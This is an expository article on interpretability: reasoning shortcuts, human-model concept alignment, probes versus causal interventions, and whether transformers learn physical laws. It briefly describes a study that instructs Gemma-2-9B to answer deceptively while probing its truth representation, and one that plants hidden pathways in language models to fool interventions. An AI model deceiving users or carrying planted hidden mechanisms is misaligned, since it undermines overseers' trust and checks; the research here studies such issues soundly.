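Such mismatches can occur even when engineers build the concepts into the system, along with a rule meant to enforce their meaning. In a neuro-symbolic system, a network reads concepts from the input and a fixed rule computes the answer from them. If developers train the system only on final answers, it can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it gets the right answers from the wrong concepts.

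Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, explain this with handwritten digits. The network looks at one image at a time and outputs a number from 0 to 9, and the rule adds the two numbers. Suppose the training data contain only two sums, where the digits on the left are images:

$$4 + 5 = 9, \qquad 3 + 2 = 5$$

The network gets both right if it reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. It can read 4 as any number $a$ from 0 to 9, as long as it reads 5 as $9-a$. It can read 3 as any number $b$ from 0 to 5, as long as it reads 2 as $5-b$. That gives 10 × 6 = 60 readings with correct sums, and 59 are wrong.

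*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a constraint problem and checks whether exactly one reading satisfies all the constraints. Here no sum connects the digits 4 and 5 with 2 and 3, so the network can misread the two pairs independently. Adding the sum 2 + 4 = 6 to the training data connects them by forcing $a = b + 1$, which leaves six readings. Adding 2 + 2 = 4 as well leaves only the correct one, because a number that gives 4 when added to itself must be 2.

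The same argument works for the full task. If the training data include every digit paired with itself, the network's reading $r(d)$ of a digit $d$ must satisfy

$$r(d) + r(d) = 2d \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(d) = d$$

According to *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), digit addition with all digit combinations is provably free of shortcuts, unlike versions that leave some out. The argument above depends on the network reading each image separately. A network that sees both images at once could swap the two digits without changing the sum.

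For other rules, even complete data isn't enough. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes each for the other will still stop every time it should, even if its training data includes every combination of the two. The error only matters when someone uses the concepts under a new rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. With this network's concepts, it would mistake pedestrians for red lights and drive on.

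Letting the network learn its own concepts and renaming them afterwards works only if it keeps different digits apart. For example, if it reads 2 as 4 and nothing else as 4, a few labelled images are enough to show that its "4" means 2. But suppose it reads 4 and 5 correctly, 3 as 0 and 2 as 5. Both training sums still come out right, but its "5" means either 2 or 5, and no renaming can separate them. Renaming can repair the 35 of the 59 wrong readings that are one-to-one, but not the 24 that merge digits. Marconato and colleagues warn that a network trained without concept labels is unlikely to learn a repairable set of concepts by chance.

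Developers can rule out many wrong readings during training by adding a second task. Marconato and colleagues suggest predicting the product as well as the sum. In this small example, that leaves four readings, rather than only the correct one as they state, because exchanging 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. All four are one-to-one, so renaming the model's concepts could correct whichever wrong reading it learned.

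Labels for the concepts themselves are more dependable, and a few may be enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) labelled one random image of each digit and trained the network to classify images by their similarity to the labelled ones. Marconato and colleagues report that these few labels rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every image would, if the images of each digit form a separate cluster. On dashcam pictures, where concepts are harder to separate, the method improved the network's concepts but did not remove all the shortcuts.

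### The odd one out

Digits have correct labels, but for most terms we can only compare the model's concept with people's judgments. Psychologists often study these judgments by showing people three pictures and asking which is the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) applied the test to networks. The two pictures with the most similar activations form a pair, and the third counts as the network's choice. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time.

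*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff et al., 2024) used this test to find out which kinds of distinction vision models share with people. *Nature* published the paper in November 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The researchers collected judgements on three kinds of triplet and then trained the models to agree with people more often. They first adjusted one large model to imitate an existing set of human judgements, on which it agreed with people 61.7% of the time. They then used that model to label many new triplets and trained the other models on those labels.

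| What the triplet tests | Agreement between people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories, such as animals and vehicles | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 66% | 46–58%, with one at 63% | 59–63% |
| Boundaries between categories | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

Before training, many models were close to human agreement on the boundaries of a category but did badly at representing how categories relate. One model represented lizards as similar to plants and fruits with matching colours and textures. After training, it represented them as similar to other animals. A rule about lizards might have worked with the original model, but a rule about animals would have been riskier.

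The trained models agreed with people on broad categories more often than people agreed with each other. This is possible because Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each model with the majority answer, which individual people often do not give. Training also made the models more uncertain where people hesitated. On broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. Training also improved ordinary image classification in 32 of 40 comparisons in which the models saw one labelled example per class.

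Adding language does not remove the gap by itself. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images, roughly matched or slightly beat the better untrained vision models, but did clearly worse than the trained ones. In a related study, *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (Simkova, 2025), networks trained to map images to a language model's representations predicted people's similarity judgements of pictures better than networks trained on category labels did.

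Language models do better when the items are words. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) reports that even small language models represent similarities between words much as people judge them, and that size is not the main factor. But when the researchers asked the models directly to judge similarity, only the largest gave answers that matched people's as closely as the internal representations did. So asking a small model what a term means can lead us to underestimate how closely its representation matches the human one.

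In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), people and models agreed fairly well when rating sentences, but much less on which sentences they treated as similar to each other. GPT was the closest to people, followed by Gemma and Mistral, while Llama showed limited agreement.

Similarity is also an imperfect guide to which cases a concept covers. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements do not behave like distances. People may find a copy more like the original than the original is like the copy, but the cosine between two activations is the same in both directions. More importantly for a specification, someone may think that a gloved hand looks more like an empty glove than like a bare hand, and still want the robot to stop for it.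 A model trained on that person's similarity judgements could wrongly learn to group the gloved hand with things the robot need not stop for.

### Terms on which people disagree

People who label hate speech often disagree about where it begins. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) tested whether two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and the older BERT-large, separate hate speech from other speech in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* They took 100 tweets labelled as hate speech and 100 labelled as not, all from the 2020 US presidential election, and averaged each model's final activations over each tweet. They then divided the typical distance between tweets with different labels by the typical distance between tweets with the same label, so a ratio of 1 means no separation.

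The ratio was 1.012 in both models. It was 1.41 in GPT-OSS-20B and 1.49 in BERT for sentences about computer science and Shakespeare, and 1.36 and 1.51 for sentences about two branches of computer science. Ponde and colleagues conclude that the separation inside the models collapses for concepts that people find ambiguous.

The models may contain a usable boundary for hate speech even if this ratio is near 1. Suppose activations have 1,000 independent, normally distributed dimensions with a variance of 1 each, and the averages for hateful and other tweets differ by 5 in just one dimension. The mean squared distance is 2,000 between tweets with the same label and 2,025 between tweets with different labels, so the ratio is 1.0125. Yet a probe on that one dimension would classify more than 99% of the tweets correctly. Cosine distance, which Ponde and colleagues used, behaves like squared distance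 when activations have similar lengths. The comparison with academic sentences is also uneven, because those sentences differ in topic while all the tweets concern one election.

If a probe did find such a boundary, the next question would be whose boundary it is. Suppose two groups of people label 100 posts. Both groups call the same 20 posts hateful, and each group adds 10 that the other finds acceptable. The F1 between the two groups is

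$$\frac{2 \times 20}{30 + 30} \approx 0.67$$

A candidate that matches the first group's labels exactly scores 1 against that group and 0.67 against the other. If the developer counts only the 20 undisputed posts as hateful, the same candidate scores 0.8, and the 10 posts it adds look like mistakes even though the first group labeled them all hateful. A single score against merged labels therefore can't distinguish a poor candidate from one that agrees with some of the annotators.

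The developer can keep the groups' labels separate and report a score for each, or record the share of people who applied the label to each post. The framework of Oikarinen and colleagues allows such shares, and a correlation can use them without rounding them to yes or no. But a share of one half can mean either that everyone is unsure or that two groups firmly disagree, so the developer still needs to know who gave which answer.

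The writer of the specification eventually has to decide how to treat the disputed posts, and measuring the model can't settle that. The writer of a rule against hurting people faces the same choice. A rule for a robot arm might reasonably count a bump as hurting someone if the person who was hit says it did, even if most of their colleagues would not have minded.

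## Testing whether the network uses what it represents

A counterpart can match a term on every case and still have no effect on what the network does. For example, a network that receives a pendulum's current angle and velocity can predict the next angle and velocity without using the energy. But the energy depends only on the angle and velocity, so a linear probe may still recover it almost perfectly from the activations. To find out whether the network uses the energy, a researcher has to change the network's representation of it during a run and see whether the output changes to match.

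### Swapping one component

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, run this test on conserved quantities, such as energy, which stay constant while a system moves. They first train a linear probe to predict the quantity $\phi(s)$ from the activation $h(s)$ for a state $s$, and report its $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\phi$ that the probe explains on held-out states. They then divide the probe's weight vector $w$ by its length to get a direction $\hat{u}$.

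They then take a target state $s$ and a donor state $s'$, and replace the target's component along $\hat{u}$ with the donor's:

$$h^{s \to s'} = h(s) + \hat{u}\,\big(\hat{u}^\top h(s') - \hat{u}^\top h(s)\big)$$

Everything perpendicular to $\hat{u}$ stays the same. The rest of the network runs on from the changed activation for one step, and a readout $g$ reduces the output to a single number. If $\Delta g$ is the change in that number and $\Delta\phi = \phi(s') - \phi(s)$, the transfer correlation over many pairs of states is

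$$\tau = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta g, \Delta\phi)$$

A correlation near 1 means the output follows the donor's value, and one near 0 means it does not. Correlation does not measure the size of an effect, so Liao and Cao also report the slope of $\Delta g$ against $\Delta\phi$.

Two controls check that the result depends on the direction. One shuffles the labels, so that each state gets another state's energy, and refits the probe. The other swaps along a random direction. If either control gives a $\tau$ well away from 0, the verdict is discarded.

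Suppose, with invented numbers, that the energy direction is $\hat{u} = (0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$, the target's activation is $(1, 2, 5)$ and the donor's is $(3, 3, 1)$. Their components along $\hat{u}$ are 2.2 and 4.2, so the swap adds $2\hat{u}$ to the target's activation and gives $(2.2,\ 3.6,\ 5)$. If the network predicts the next velocity with the weights $(4, -3, 1)$, the prediction is $4 - 6 + 5 = 3$ before the swap and $8.8 - 10.8 + 5 = 3$ after it, so the swap doesn't change the prediction. A second output, with the weights $(3, 4, 0)$, gives the energy. The swap raises it from 11 to 21, the donor's energy. Both outputs are computed from the same activation, so the swap affects them differently only because their weights differ.

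### The pendulum and five other systems

Liao and Cao found this pattern in a small network that they had trained to predict a pendulum's next state. The energy probe had an $R^2$ of 1.00, but $\tau$ was −0.01. They then froze the network and trained a new output head on the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends only on its energy. At this head's output, the same swap gave a $\tau$ of +0.97, with a slope 25 times as large as for a random direction.

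| System | Quantity | Probe $R^2$ | $\tau$ for the next state | $\tau$ for a related target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | +0.97 |
| Electrical circuit with a coil and capacitor | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Particle attracted to a centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| Wave on a 32-number grid | Energy | 0.99 (disputed below) | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Two bodies in orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | +0.39 |
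| Poseidon-B, a fluid model | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | +0.06 | +0.85 |

Liao and Cao tested Poseidon-B, a model with 158 million weights, on 512 trajectories of an incompressible fluid. Other researchers had trained the model, so the result does not depend on how Liao and Cao train networks. Swapping the total of one component of the fluid's velocity had almost no effect in the middle of the model, but near the output $\tau$ rose to +0.36. Swapping kinetic energy had almost no effect at either depth.

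Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective decides whether a network uses a quantity, and that a probe cannot show it.

### How much of the result is automatic

The high values in the last column are not very surprising, because training a head to predict energy from an activation is nearly the same problem as training a probe to do so. The two therefore tend to find similar directions. In the invented example above, the energy output's weights $(3, 4, 0)$ were five times the probe's direction. When the directions are similar, changing the activation along the probe's direction changes the head's output almost by construction. However, the head can also rely on other directions that carry energy, which may be why the circuit reached only +0.31. A head added afterwards shows that the information is usable, but not that the original network uses it.

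The same objection applies to the experiment that Liao and Cao call the cleanest control in the paper. For two bodies joined by a spring, swapping total momentum $P$ moved the next-state prediction, which they attribute to algebra because momentum is a weighted sum of the predicted velocities. They then trained a head to output $\mathrm{asinh}(P)$, and $\tau$ became +0.60. In their view, only the algebra of the output had changed. However, $\mathrm{asinh}(P)$ rises whenever $P$ does, so the new head was trained to output momentum on a different scale. The starting value of $\tau$ is also unreliable, because the paper gives it as −1.02 in one place, which is impossible for a correlation, and as −0.69 in another.

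The values near 0 may be partly automatic too. Liao and Cao describe the next-state readout as one coordinate of the prediction. Suppose this coordinate is the pendulum's velocity, and the pendulum swings left as often as right. Two donors at the bottom of the swing, with velocities of +3 and −3, have the same energy. If we copied a donor's entire activation into the target, the network would predict the donor's next velocity, which would be positive for one and negative for the other. Over many donors, the predicted velocities would average to 0 at every energy. The transfer correlation and the slope would therefore both be about 0, even though the whole prediction came from the donor. A better readout would be the energy of the predicted state, which would follow the donor's energy if the whole activation were copied.

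The test can also miss real use when a network carries energy redundantly, along several directions, because replacing one leaves the others intact. Liao and Cao say that this makes their positive values lower bounds. In their networks with a head for energy, $\tau$ fell from +0.70 with 16 hidden units to +0.19 with 64, while the probe's $R^2$ stayed at 0.98. For the pendulum, a more conservative estimate was +0.17, compared with the headline +0.97. Since the test can give 0.19 for a head whose only task is to report energy, a value near 0 for the next state is weak evidence that the network ignores energy. Liao and Cao partly addressed this by swapping 5 and 16 dimensions at once, which had no more effect than swapping random subspaces. But they note that random subspaces can carry some of a redundant quantity, so the comparison is not clean.

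The wave system doesn't belong in the paper's main table as it stands. The table gives an $R^2$ of 0.99, but that figure comes from a network that Liao and Cao trained on the energy itself, not from the next-state network. According to the paper's text and appendix, a linear probe decoded energy from the next-state network with an $R^2$ of only 0.13, which is too low for energy in that network to count as decodable but unused.

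The central claim is still plausible for the pendulum, because a full description of the present state is enough to predict the next one. The experiments support it less strongly than the contrast between −0.01 and +0.97 suggests.

### Predicting failure outside the training range

Liao and Cao also tested whether the swap can predict which models will fail in new conditions. They used twelve models for a task in which a misleading shortcut also worked on the training data. The probe's $R^2$ for the right quantity was 1.00 in every model. For each model, they calculated a gap by subtracting $\tau$ for the next state from $\tau$ for the related target. Six models had a gap of about −0.13 and were right 14% of the time outside the training range. The other six had a gap of about +0.66 and were always right. Across all twelve, the correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.97.

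That correlation comes from two tight clusters, so any measure that separates them would give a correlation close to 1, even if it could not rank the models within each cluster. The result is closer to one successful comparison between two kinds of model than to twelve independent predictions, and it comes from one artificial task. Even so, an auditor who relied on the probe would have approved all twelve models, including the six that failed.

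### Truth, brackets and names

Language models show the same gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses, and the tests here use the model's own output, with no added head. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They then used a sparse autoencoder to list the features closest to the probe's direction and the features to which the answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

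Deleting the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. Deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%. In repeated runs the averages were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so the difference is real but smaller than in the headline figures. The deletions did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct. Editing this representation to enforce a rule about honesty would therefore have biased the model towards "False".

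Deleting a component tests whether the network can manage without it, but the network may still use a component it can manage without. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to complete sequences such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent open one. Probes could decode how many brackets were open at each point, but deleting that information barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Further interventions showed that the directions encoding the number of open brackets help to compute where the attention goes, so the model was using them even though it performed almost as well without them.

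A component's effect can also change when its activity does not. Munigety reworded the name-completion prompts given to GPT-2 small and found that the features for particular names still responded strongly. But deleting a feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.42 logits, compared with 0.89 on the original prompts. The features that responded most selectively to one name tended to have the smallest effects, although this comes from only ten features.

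A probe sometimes misses information that the network uses, so a poor probe result doesn't prove that a component is irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in vision models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations changed the count even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

### Causal abstraction

A single swap tests one variable. Causal abstraction is the general theory of when a whole network carries out a given algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) shows that swaps, deletions and steering (such as adding the "desperate" vector to Claude's activations) are all special cases of this theory.

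*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the theory with a task from animal psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects within each pair match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm first computes $B_1$, whether the first pair matches, and $B_2$, whether the second pair matches. It then checks whether $B_1 = B_2$.

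If the first pair is two circles and the second is a star and a moon, $B_1$ is yes and $B_2$ is no, so the answer is no. Replacing $B_2$ with its value from another input, whose second pair is two moons, changes both $B_2$ and the answer to yes. If some part of a network's activations corresponds to $B_2$, then copying that part from the network's run on the other input into its run on the original one should change the network's answer in the same way. The share of such swaps that give the answer the algorithm predicts is called interchange intervention accuracy.

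For an exact match, this has to work for every intervention $i$ under consideration:

$$T\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{A}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the network after the intervention, $T$ translates the network's states into the algorithm's, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. Changing the network and then translating its state must give the same result as changing the algorithm directly. This test is stricter than checking whether the output changes, because the output must change to the value the algorithm gives.

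In networks that had learned the pairs task, researchers found no group of individual units that corresponded to $B_1$ or $B_2$, but they found both variables after rotating the space of activations. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation to make the swaps succeed as often as possible.

### When a successful swap misleads

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complicated. Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough translation can recover the input from the activation, run the algorithm itself and choose an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Researchers would then be attributing to the network a computation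 that the translation performs.

This happened in practice with language models that had random, untrained weights. Flexible translations reached 100% interchange accuracy on the name-completion task, even though these models cannot do the task. Linear translations came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Allowing only linear translations therefore keeps the test meaningful, but it can miss concepts that a network represents nonlinearly. Liao and Cao's swap avoids the problem with flexible translations because it uses one fixed direction.

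A swap can still create an activation that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1, 0)$ and the second from $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the origin. In the pendulum network, the swap combines one state's energy with another state's angle and velocity, and no real pendulum has that combination. Grant and colleagues point out that such departures are harmless if later layers ignore them. They are harmful if they switch on a pathway that the network never normally uses, because the swap can then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

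Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily this can happen by planting such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could switch on when a swap pushed the activations out of their usual range. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when distributed alignment search learned the direction with a pathway already in place, most kinds of pathway supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps. Checking how far the swapped activation was from natural ones did not expose these cases, and two common distance measures did worse than guessing on this task.

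The problem seems to be much rarer in models that nobody has tampered with. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps depended on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B the figure reached about 30%, but only in a test that barred the search from the directions it would normally find. Liu and Chen's detector is unreliable when every unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, so the low figures do not rule out hidden pathways of that kind. The risk of finding a false pathway is greatest when a search chooses a direction because it produces the right output, and lower when the direction comes from a probe and is chosen before anyone looks at the output.

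### What a specification can claim

Suppose a robot arm must stop when a hand is near its blade, and a probe on its camera network detects this accurately. The probe alone can justify a monitor that triggers a separate emergency stop, whether or not the arm's own controller uses the information. In Munigety's experiment, the rewording halved the name features' effect on the output, but the features continued to separate the test prompts perfectly. The monitor would still need testing with gloved hands, in poor lighting and in any other conditions the arm will operate in.

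The probe cannot show that the arm stops because its network detects a hand. To test this, an engineer should copy the "hand near blade" component from the network's representation of a picture with a hand into its representation of one without, and check that the controller's own output changes to "stop". They should also make the reverse swap. If the arm still stops after that, either the network has another copy of the information or something else in the picture is making it stop. Swapping components along random directions should have little effect in either case.

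If both swaps work, the engineer can write in the specification that this component influences stopping, at this layer and for the kinds of picture tested. The swaps don't show that nothing else influences stopping, or that the influence will remain after a change of camera or further training. If the swaps fail, the engineer should try larger subspaces and other layers before concluding that the network doesn't use information about hands. Until one of those tests succeeds, the specification should rely on the separate emergency stop.

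## Testing whether a network has learned a physical law

Researchers can check a physical term against a known law, which doesn't depend on annotators' opinions. For example, the gravitational force on a planet is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from the star. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by fitting ellipses to their paths, without knowing this law. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns the law that explains them.

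### A transformer that predicts orbits

Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so predicting a planet's next position became like predicting the next word. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

The transformer's predictions on new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. That figure alone is weak evidence of learning, because planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position explains about 99.8% of the variation around an orbit's average. But the transformer had clearly learned something about orbits, because its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting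 100 steps ahead.

To find out what the model had learned, the researchers used an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when its examples leave the choice open. The researchers gave the trained model many tiny new tasks in which the answer depended only on the true state of the system, then checked how it filled in the cases it had not seen. Unlike a linear probe, this test does not examine activations.

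The simplest example is an agent that moves along a line with five positions. It starts at position 1, and each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. For each new task, the researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to each position and fine-tune the model (train it further) on 100 labelled sequences. If the model has learned to track position, it should give those two sequences the same label in every such task.

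Write $\phi(x)$ for the true state after sequence $x$, and $\hat m_D(x)$ for the label that the model predicts after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. Two scores measure the bias:

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB is high if the model gives the same label to sequences that share a state, and D-IB is high if it gives different labels to sequences in different states. After rescaling, 1 is perfect for both. A model has to do well on both, because one that gives every sequence the same label gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that labels at random gets an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running memory from token to token, scored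 0.78 and 0.92.

The state of an orbit is a list of masses, relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues created 100 tasks in which the answer was a simple linear function of this list and fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

### Five laws of gravity

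The researchers then tested force directly. They fine-tuned the transformer on our solar system, giving it the true force for 1% of the observations, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then fitted a formula to its predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula was $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They repeated the search on five samples and got a different formula each time.

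| Sample | Formula for the force | Depends on distance? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)} + 1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ | Yes |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ | No |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ | No |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ | Yes |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ | No |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. The same search recovered the correct law from all five samples when it ran on the predictions of an "oracle", a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

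Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for that is weak, because the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from one test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If the predictions follow a law, it should be the same in all five samples. The five formulas suggest that no short formula fits the predictions well, so the search returned whatever happened to fit each draw.

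The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. A planet's own mass barely affects its path, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is harder to move by the same factor. The simulated planets' masses differed by a factor of up to 10,000, so even a model that had learned Newton's law perfectly could not have worked out the force on a planet from its orbit alone. The researchers partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. The transformer could in principle have learned the planet's mass from those points, whereas the oracle was given the mass directly. The transformer also failed the test on our own solar system, which avoids this problem because the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1.

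A model can also know a law without applying it unprompted. Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them. The prompt called the forces "outcomes" and did not mention force. In the paper's printed example, a planet at $(-26.06, -7.01)$ has the outcome 0.0000290767. Multiplying this by the squared distance, 728.3, gives 0.0212, and the same calculation for the next labelled point also gives 0.0212. Anyone who suspected an inverse-square law could fill in the other 440 values with a calculator. Most of the models' answers were poor, although all three had trained on large amounts of text about physics.

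### Boards that allow the same moves

The best-known evidence that a network can learn a world model comes from the board game Othello, in which players place pieces and flip the ones they enclose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how researchers trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Probes could recover the whole board from its activations. When the researchers edited this internal board, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Linear probes could decode the board only when the researchers labelled pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

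Vafa and colleagues reached a less favourable result with the inductive bias probe. Their transformer's top choice of move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the transformer scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. They suspected that it was treating boards that allow the same next moves as the same board. To check, they calculated the second score separately for pairs of different boards with different legal moves, where it was 0.63, and pairs with the same legal moves, where it was 0.46. All five types of network they tested scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. They also fine-tuned a network to write out the board. It often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

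Part of the gap may have a simpler cause. Boards that allow the same moves probably have more pieces in common, so a model that treats similar boards similarly would also confuse them more often.

The claim that these scores predict how well a model transfers to new tasks has a bigger problem. The pretrained transformer learned to identify which player had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one, yet the untrained one had the better inductive bias scores (0.71 and 0.84). Across ten networks, the paper correlates accuracy on three such tasks with the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and reports the correlations without their signs as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. Recalculating them from the paper's tables shows that all three are negative, so networks with higher ratios transferred worse. This is partly due to an untrained network whose predictions were close to noise and whose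 ratio is by far the highest, but the correlations are also negative among the five pretrained networks alone. These results remove the main evidence that the probe predicts useful transfer, though they don't show that it measures the opposite of what it should.

The editing and fine-tuning results can both be right. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) found signs that an Othello transformer assembles the board in its middle layers. Its last layers only need to hold the legal moves. Editing the middle layers would then change the moves, while fine-tuning on 100 examples might mostly pick up what is in the last layers.

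Brodjian and colleagues also changed the rules of the game to see when a network comes to depend on the board. In one variant, pieces never flip and every game fills the same chequerboard in a different order, so a piece's colour depends only on its square. Probes could still decode the board in every variant, but each simplification of the rules made editing it less effective. A network seems to build an editable board when the rules make it hard to predict moves in any other way.

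### Ellipses instead of forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offered an explanation for the failure on orbits, beginning with the tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins is represented by a list of numbers that starts out random, so the network has to learn the layout of space from data, including that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear direction through these lists recovered a bin's true coordinate with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points.

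In small experiments with a wave in one dimension, the error in this map depended on the number of training tokens $D$ and the number of bins $V$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, halving the number of bins improves the map slightly more than doubling the data does. But bins that are too wide make predictions coarse, which limits how far this helps.

Liu and colleagues go too far when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity. They measured the lists of numbers at the input, before any layer had processed them. The later layers must recover positions very precisely, or the transformer could not predict the next position so well.

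Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct these errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than tokens at every dataset size.

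Even then, whether the network represented Newton's description or a different one depended on its context length, the number of past positions it took as input.

| Context length | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | About 0.999 | About 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 positions | About 0.9 | About 0.998 | Lower |

A network given 100 of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did. A network given only two cannot fit an ellipse directly, but it can work out the planet's velocity and how gravity will bend its path. The Keplerian network predicted better because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them.

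Part of the high score for force follows from the set-up. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, the acceleration is approximately

$$a_i \approx \frac{r_{i+1} - 2r_i + r_{i-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the position at step $i$. A network that receives two positions and accurately predicts the third therefore has the acceleration available as a weighted sum of its inputs and output, which is all a linear probe needs. This accounts for the components of the force along each axis but not for its overall strength, which is not a weighted sum of positions. The probes also show only that the force is decodable, and the pendulum's energy was decodable too, in a network that may never have used it.

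A short context would not fix the original experiment either. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, but in the data that Vafa and colleagues used, stars had between half and five times the mass of the sun. A planet's path bends more around a heavier star, and a network cannot infer the star's mass from two positions, so it would need at least three.

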